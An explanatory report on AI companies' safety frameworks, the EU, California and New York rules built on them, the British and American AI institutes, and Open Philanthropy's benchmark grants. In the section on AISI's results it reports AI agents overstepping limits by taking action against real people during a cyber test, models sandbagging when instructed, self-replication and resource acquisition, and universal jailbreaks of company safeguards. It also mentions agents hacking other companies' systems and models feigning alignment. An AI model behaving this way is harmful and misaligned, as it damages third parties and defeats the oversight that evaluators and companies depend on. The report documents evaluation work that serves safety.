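OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

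The policy researchers Williams and Freund reported in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted safety frameworks by early 2026. Some of those companies had not signed the Seoul commitments, and some signatories have not published a framework.

The frameworks have more in common on thresholds than on who should check the results.

| Framework | Who tests | How often | Outside review |
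|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its own experts, and outsiders "as appropriate" | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any significantly more capable model it releases | Required in narrow circumstances |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Its Preparedness team | Before, during and after training, including at every doubling of effective compute | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI chooses |
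| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Its own staff | At every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training | A subject for future work |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The companies | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Companies consider outside evaluations where appropriate |

At these intervals, a company that increased its effective compute 64-fold would have to run six rounds of tests under OpenAI's first framework, three under Anthropic's original policy and two under Google DeepMind's, not counting rounds triggered by time or further training.

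OpenAI later weakened its promise of outside checks. Under its April 2025 framework, it works with third-party evaluators if suitable ones are available and it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. It may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

None of these companies promised a specific number of evaluators in its framework, and the frameworks are little help in estimating how many evaluators the companies employ. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals. The best evidence of strain is Anthropic's complaint that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests.

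People who aren't evaluators also do much of the work that follows a test result. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of Anthropic's policy, described the work of maintaining the biological safeguards. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them working as the classifiers and products changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners offering Anthropic's models used the same protections. A framework can therefore create many safety jobs but far fewer evaluation jobs.

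### From company promises to legal duties

Anthropic (2026) counts the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the successes of its policy. Under all three, developers of the most advanced models write frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The three differ a lot in what they require of evaluators.

European law has the strictest requirements. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models too.

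A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified ones early enough and found none. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the AI Act still requires them to evaluate their models and to show in some other way that they comply.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators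 took part, though they could comply by reporting that none did.

These developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Companies therefore have a use for test results even when they have no release planned.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. Like California, New York lets developers choose their tests and doesn't make them hire an outside evaluator.

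Of these rules, only the European ones directly require developers to evaluate their models, and only the code calls for outsiders to take part. In California and New York, the duty to test comes from what a company has written in its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because they must do only the testing they commit to. Anthropic now meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing everything it owes regulators.

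These laws can explain only part of the field's growth, because much of it came first. METR and Apollo started work before the EU adopted the AI Act, and both had grown a great deal before California passed its law. Founders and funders may have expected laws like these, as Apollo's founders openly did. But companies made their promises earlier, and those promises more plausibly created the demand for the evaluators hired in 2024.

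### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, the company would have to pause. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which doesn't include that commitment.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that evaluations had given unclear results. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials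 also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A company can manage this kind of uncertainty by adding safeguards just in case, but it is a much weaker basis for asking a competitor to slow down. Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that models would cross early enough for serious risk to be prevented and late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. He also wrote that the early case for these policies had overestimated how much the world would learn about the risks from capability evaluations.

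Anthropic's other reasons were political and practical. It had hoped governments would act, but found that politicians had shifted their focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards it expected to need for stronger models also looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which concluded that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

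Anthropic thought a pause by one company might also make things worse. Developers with weaker protections would move ahead and set the pace, while the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic wrote that this situation hadn't arisen yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold. Williams and Freund explain that such a declaration could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. The people interpreting the tests would have known this, so tying the company's obligations to test results could make their interpretations less honest.

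Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it now lists protection against theft by most state hackers only as a recommendation for the industry. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic doesn't regard as hard commitments. Anthropic also added sabotage by misaligned AI systems to the dangers the policy covers, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons and the references to cyber operations.

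Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay, but it no longer commits the company to stopping while less careful competitors carry on. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold for automated AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match their safety.

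Karnofsky defended the change by arguing that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal. He and METR had wanted these policies to push companies to develop safeguards faster, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thought the policies had partly achieved the first goal. In his view, Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to biological jailbreaks without its policy, though he wasn't sure the result was worth the effort.

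Karnofsky was more worried about the higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions that would slow the company about as much. He thought a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He didn't rule out a unilateral pause in other circumstances, but he didn't think anyone could define those circumstances well enough to make a commitment.

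Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had described the policy as binding, and argued that a policy the company can rewrite at any time isn't a commitment. Another thought people had made career decisions because of the policy. Karnofsky wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment, but he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. Some critics also pointed to his financial interest in Anthropic, where he works and where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

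The policy's history partly supports both sides. METR's original proposal allowed for clauses that would let a company continue if less careful competitors were rushing ahead. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception in a footnote. Readers of the 2023 policy had good reason to think that Anthropic would pause in most cases, but the footnote weakened that reason.

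Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if the real problem is competition.

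Karnofsky wrote that regulation was nowhere near requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. A critic objected that the EU code already commits companies to go ahead only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. The objection is fair, but companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code may stop fewer models than it appears to.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

The new policy changes how Anthropic uses test results. Every three to six months, the company now publishes a Risk Report that combines evidence about what its models can do, what they tend to do and how well the safeguards work into an overall judgement of the risk. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Evaluators still supply much of the evidence,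 but a bad result now more often leads to an explanation than to a fixed consequence.

Anthropic's staff write the report, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company must get an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, has also been able to demand one. Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

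Compulsory reviews have fairly strict conditions. Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead, including when a model only pretends to be aligned. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, their success shouldn't depend entirely on work for AI companies, and the Trust must approve them. They see almost all of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic can stop them from revealing confidential information, but not from criticising the company.

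METR takes no money from AI companies, so it meets the financial conditions more easily than an evaluator that depends on contracts from them. Karnofsky attributed the late start to a shortage of organisations able to do such reviews. He hoped a firm commitment to future reviews would show potential reviewers that there would be demand. Anthropic began trying out reviews before it had to, and one of these was METR's critical review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment in October 2026.

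### Washington asks for early access and auditors

US federal officials took up testing again in 2026, mostly without making it a legal requirement. An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). Officials went through the finished framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August.

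The White House didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country couldn't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology, according to Fortune (2026). The threshold for which models the government wants to test is also classified. Company frameworks at least let outsiders compare a published threshold with a published result.

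"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on developers. In June the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then let them return after working with the company on their security. Other developers could see what might happen if they released a model that worried officials.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario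 Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. In a poll taken that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also agreed to try to stop their AI tools from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.

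The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. All six, with SpaceX now representing xAI, said that by 31 December they would each bring in an outside auditor and set up a team to monitor their models' safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards and aim for a committee of independent directors to review their compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

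It isn't clear how much of this work will go to organisations like METR and Apollo. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the internal controls are meant to monitor whether models are aligned in critical areas and keep them from accessing systems unexpectedly. An auditor could check those controls without testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

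Cybersecurity firms also want the business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors and called the accord's approach to independent assessment a giant loophole. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and so would benefit if auditors had to be accredited. The question is still a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor that knows little about dangerous capabilities.

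### Demand after the promises weakened

There is little sign that demand for tests fell after February 2026, as it should have if companies had wanted them mainly to decide when to pause. Anthropic kept testing its models and produced more detailed reports on them. The European and state rules didn't depend on its promise to pause. METR found donors for a large expansion, and OpenAI agreed to its pilot with Apollo. The American government was asking for early access to models by the summer, and for auditors by the autumn.

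Some of this demand, though, is for work other than capability evaluation. Anthropic's reports need evidence about safeguards and models' conduct as well as capabilities, and the White House accord is mainly about conduct. A group that only wrote biology tests would have gained less from the events of 2026 than one that could also investigate a company's monitoring. METR and Apollo were better placed to benefit because both had started to broaden their work before these rules arrived.

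After Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, governments, donors and the companies themselves kept asking for evaluators, so hardly anyone had to choose between leaving the field and finding other support. If demand for testing had collapsed too, those choices might have helped to show why people had joined.

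## The British and American AI institutes

By McAleese's count, half the staff at the three specialist evaluators in 2025 worked for the British government. Their jobs exist because ministers decided in 2023 that the state should test AI models itself, and paid for a team to do it. This is the clearest case of policy demand creating evaluation work. The United States set up a similar institute about the same time but gave it far less money. Its name, leaders and freedom to publish have since changed with the politics in Washington.

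### From taskforce to institute

The Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million. In its first 11 weeks, the taskforce recruited an advisory board of national security and machine-learning leaders, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. By the end of October, it had tripled the capacity of its research team.

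In November, around the time of the summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, or AISI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed the money. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed at Bletchley to work together on safety tests, according to the AI Security Institute.

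Between October 2023 and early February 2024, 23 researchers joined AISI. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and announced an office in San Francisco to help it hire more. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26, it had grown to over 100 technical staff and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

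### Why ministers wanted their own tests

In 2023 AI companies did most of the testing of their own models, and nobody outside could verify the results. DSIT saw no common standard of quality in this testing. It also argued that some tests required such sensitive national security knowledge that only governments could run them. Ministers expected to legislate on AI eventually and wanted to understand it better first. The Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment", and the institute's mission was to minimise further surprises.

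A minister could want all this without any view on how hard alignment is, because misuse would be dangerous even if alignment were easy. The institute's first priorities were misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer restrain an AI system. Only the last is mainly about alignment, and ministers wrote merely that some experts were concerned about it. They also had economic motives, hoping that more people in Britain would adopt AI if it were safer and that the country would become a global centre for safety research.

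Beliefs about alignment probably still helped put loss of control on the list. In the foreword, Donelan acknowledged that some risks were contentious and quoted the mathematician I. J. Good on why science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. But the case for the institute would have held up without that item. In March 2026 a Labour minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave much the same reason for the work as the Conservatives had. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his answer that AISI measures what advanced AI can do and recommends precautions "to ensure we stay ahead of AI impacts".

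Government demand explains why these jobs existed better than why people took them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford while paying less than the private sector. Some recruits presumably cared enough about the risks to accept a lower salary.

### Joint tests and free software

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* describes its main kinds of test: automated benchmarks, in-depth questioning by experts on a particular threat, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps novices or students with part of a potentially harmful task.

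In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and share access to them. They published the results of joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests gave both governments their own evidence about two leading models, but only because the companies had agreed to provide the models.

AISI also gave away its evaluation software, Inspect, in spring 2024. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools, keeps track of a long exchange and scores the result. It can also have one AI model grade another's answers. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented Inspect as a way to help many more groups develop tests. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national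 institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, including some in the United States. A new evaluation group can start work without first building its own testing system.

### Two years of results

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its tests. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model.

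For biology and chemistry, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%. A model could therefore be "far beyond PhD level" on this test and still miss almost four marks in ten. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, who got 44%.

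A model that answers questions correctly may not be able to help someone make a weapon, so AISI also studied what people could do with a model's help. It asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those using only the internet. Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean a success rate of about 54% in the other group, and AISI's margin of error would allow anything from about 41% to 66%.

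AISI checked some model-written instructions in a real laboratory, and found in other studies that novices could complete hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but that doesn't prove the extra use helped, since more determined people may have both used it more and worked harder.

The cyber results depend on experts' estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. AISI used these estimates to find the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, which is the basis for the estimate of a doubling every eight months. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from below 9% in late 2023 to 50%. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could finish a task that normally needs more than ten years' experience.

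Models did worse when they had to complete many steps in sequence. AISI built a computer network that a model had to break into in nine stages, and reported results for the first three. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of the three, but seldom completed the other two.

These scores probably understate what the models can do. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved setup, a model also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as much text processing as before. A criminal group that spent longer on such improvements might get even better results.

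AISI also attacked the safeguards that companies put around their models, and found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness that got one model to answer questions about biological weapons. The same job took over seven hours and a new method on a model released six months later. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and AISI attributed the differences in effort mostly to how much work companies had done on their defences.

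Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were better at getting money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. Some would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to, but AISI hadn't seen any do so without being told.

Many of these numbers are now out of date, but AISI can use the same method to track newer models. In 2026 AISI found that the best downloadable models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If evaluators find a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model, governments may have only about half a year before people can download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

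### No certificate of safety

None of these tests can show that a model is safe, and the institute has said so from the beginning. DSIT wrote in 2023 that AISI would not designate any AI system as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release one. It added that AISI's evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests and might miss the full extent of a model's abilities. A year later AISI wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates". The AI Security Institute has also said that the science is too young for outside evaluators to give confident assurances of safety.

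Ministers had complained that outsiders couldn't check the companies' tests, and outsiders can't fully check AISI's work either. It withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and some results because they are sensitive. Its findings are easier to trust because it has no product to sell, but readers still can't verify many of them. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that AISI declined in May 2024 to name the models it had tested. That same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, questioned how effective AISI could be while its testing was voluntary.

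The tests can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had taken "sustained action against real people" during a cyber evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test more realistic, since a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs they used it against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. Several AISI teams had to work on these changes, and by 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing.

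### Research beyond the tests

AISI's founding paper treated evaluations as insufficient and gave the institute a second job of doing basic safety research. In October 2024 AISI invited researchers in universities, companies and charities to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, which concerns AI's effects on society and the systems it depends on. It announced 20 awards in April 2025. Together they were worth at most £4 million, a small sum compared with the taskforce's initial £100 million.

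AISI's research now includes alignment. AISI says that in December 2025 it expanded its work with Google DeepMind to include shared data and joint papers on questions such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. It has also moved closer to telling companies how to work. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need, because dangers now appear while companies are still building a model. AISI hopes these practices can later inform formal standards, but it isn't trying to make them compulsory. Because AISI does this other work too, its growth overstates the growth of testing.

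### The American institute

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute after the President's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", MeriTalk reported, but he indicated that the centre would still deal with safety. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI.

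The centre's mission has changed more than its tests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign AI systems, checks those from adversaries for hidden malicious behaviour, and opposes foreign rules that it considers burdensome to American companies. The description doesn't mention loss of control, which was one of AISI's four original priorities.

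CAISI does this with very little money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another government fund, which brings the total to about $15 million a year, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times as much. These comparisons imply that AISI receives roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

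| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding, 2026 | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total staff |
| Dangers it was set up or told to test for | Misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards, loss of control | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
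| Legal power to demand a model | None | None |

### Testing under political pressure

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

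CAISI kept testing models throughout. In May it signed agreements with three more developers (Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The Commerce Department soon deleted a section of its website about the agreements without explanation. CAISI also appears to have tested an Anthropic model a few days before the government took it off the market in June. But according to Transformer, the results had little influence on that decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

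That month the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House urging it to let the centre publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre has since published tests of Chinese models, including a joint one with AISI that July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The centre also still writes guidance for evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things. The order seems to have mainly affected what the public learns about American models.

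Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two of the President's advisers. Some critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a team close to the President may get a larger budget but have less freedom to publish.

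Congress could make the centre more secure. No dedicated law sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can easily change them. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding from $15 million to $20 million. IFP, a think tank, considers the current funding too little for the work the administration has given the centre.

AISI has had more stable support at home, but it depends on American companies and therefore on Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. An American official explained that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The models included Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested before its release.

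AISI got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that a change in the law could give it the right to demand access to models, but for now it relies on the companies' goodwill. They suggest that AISI put more effort into work that doesn't require early access, such as developing Inspect and helping British testing firms become trusted suppliers.

Dangerous capability tests have continued after a change of government in both countries, probably because cyberattacks and biological weapons worry politicians of every party. Politics has had less effect on whether the tests happen than on how many evaluators the state employs, whether they study loss of control, and who sees their results. By the summer of 2026, warning the public about American models was no longer part of an evaluator's job at CAISI, though the testing continued.

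## Open Philanthropy's grants for capability tests

When the British and American institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, they used several sets of tasks written by outsiders. Two of those sets came from a grant programme at Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which asked for proposals for capability tests in November 2023 and again in early 2025. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) links the new name to the organisation's growing number of donors. The foundation Good Ventures is still its largest donor.

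### Tests that both sides would accept

Ajeya Cotra, who led the 2023 programme, was worried about a disagreement among experts that existing tests couldn't settle. In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), she wrote that some expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others thought people had overstated what language models could do.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* cites a forecasting tournament from late 2022 to illustrate the problem. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 7.5% among the third of participants most worried about AI and 0.01% among the least worried third. Yet both groups expected nearly the same scores on two popular benchmarks by 2030, about 87% on one and 89% on the other, so scores like those would have given neither group a reason to change its mind.

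A follow-up project found that worried and sceptical experts did disagree about whether ARC Evals (now METR), or a similar project, would conclude by 2030 that a leading model could plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The worried group's median forecast was 28.3%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

A simple calculation shows why this kind of test is useful. Suppose an observer thinks the two groups are equally likely to understand AI correctly. If evaluators reach that conclusion by 2030, the observer should raise the worried group's chance of being right from 50% to 28.3/(28.3 + 1), or about 97%. If they don't, the observer should lower it to 71.7/(71.7 + 99), or 42%. An alarming result would therefore change the observer's view much more than a reassuring one. People don't change their minds this neatly, but the sceptics did expect an alarming result to make them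 more concerned.

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks with realistic tasks, the hardest of which would take a human expert at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to rise gradually as models improved, so that people would have some warning. To get this, it would accept a benchmark that had only ten or twenty tasks, cost thousands of dollars to run and needed people to grade the results. Applicants couldn't propose tests of a model's values, or of whether it refuses harmful requests, because the programme was about what agents can do when they don't refuse.

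The call was broader than dangerous capability evaluation. It covered agents that could replace workers in large professions, as well as agents that could steal billions of dollars or kill thousands of people.

Open Philanthropy had policy in mind from the start. It thought that very strict limits on AI, perhaps even a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced models, could be justified if agents would soon outperform people across the board, but would be a huge overreach if the fears were science fiction. In the slides for its November webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, it pointed out that much regulation and self-regulation already depended on capability evaluations.

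Cotra had drafted the plan in July and August 2023, before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. She already hoped for a system of precautions tied to capabilities. Like METR's founders, she was preparing for policy demand she expected and wanted.

### Where the $25 million went

Open Philanthropy offered between $300,000 and $3 million per project, and had made $25 million in grants by the time it closed the call in July 2024. One of the largest went to FutureHouse. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* describes the nonprofit as trying to build semi-autonomous AI scientists. The seven grants below make up a little over half of the total.

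| Recipient | Amount | What the benchmark measures | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cyberattacks | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, repeating and conducting scientific studies | Open Philanthropy |
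| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |

Four of these grants, worth about $7.5 million, were for cybersecurity. Many recipients were university researchers who needed no particular view on alignment to do the work. Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* records another $863,143 for a team led by Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Grants like these let a funder with strong beliefs about AI risk pay for tests by people who may not share those beliefs.

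The FutureHouse and Stanford projects produced LAB-Bench and Cybench, which both governments used in their tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. LAB-Bench covers skills such as designing laboratory protocols and interpreting figures. Cybench uses puzzles like those in hacking competitions. Stanford Law School's *AI Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins Cybersecurity Prize* describes it as a tool for testing models on high-risk cybersecurity tasks.

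The governments also used METR's tasks. Open Philanthropy at first listed these tasks, along with LAB-Bench and Cybench, as examples of what the 2023 call had paid for. A later version of the page, Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, leaves out METR's tasks. METR was probably never part of the programme. Cotra had ruled it out as an applicant because she is married to Paul Christiano, who then ran METR's parent organisation.

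Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists the adoption of Cybench and LAB-Bench by national institutes among the successes of ten years of grants. Adoption shows that governments wanted these tests, but it is weaker evidence that the tests made anyone safer, because a government can run a test without changing any decision.

### The risk of speeding up AI

Cotra expected the programme to make superhuman AI arrive sooner. Better tests might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers see which changes to a model work. She thought faster progress was harmful, other things being equal, because the world wasn't ready for very powerful AI. But she believed the benefits were greater. If powerful AI was close, tests could convince people that it was, and they would make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities.

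Before launching the programme, Cotra wanted to know whether most informed people would rather stop it, so she asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing extreme risks from AI. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reports answers from 30 of them. Eleven were positive about the programme, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Their first reactions were less favourable, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

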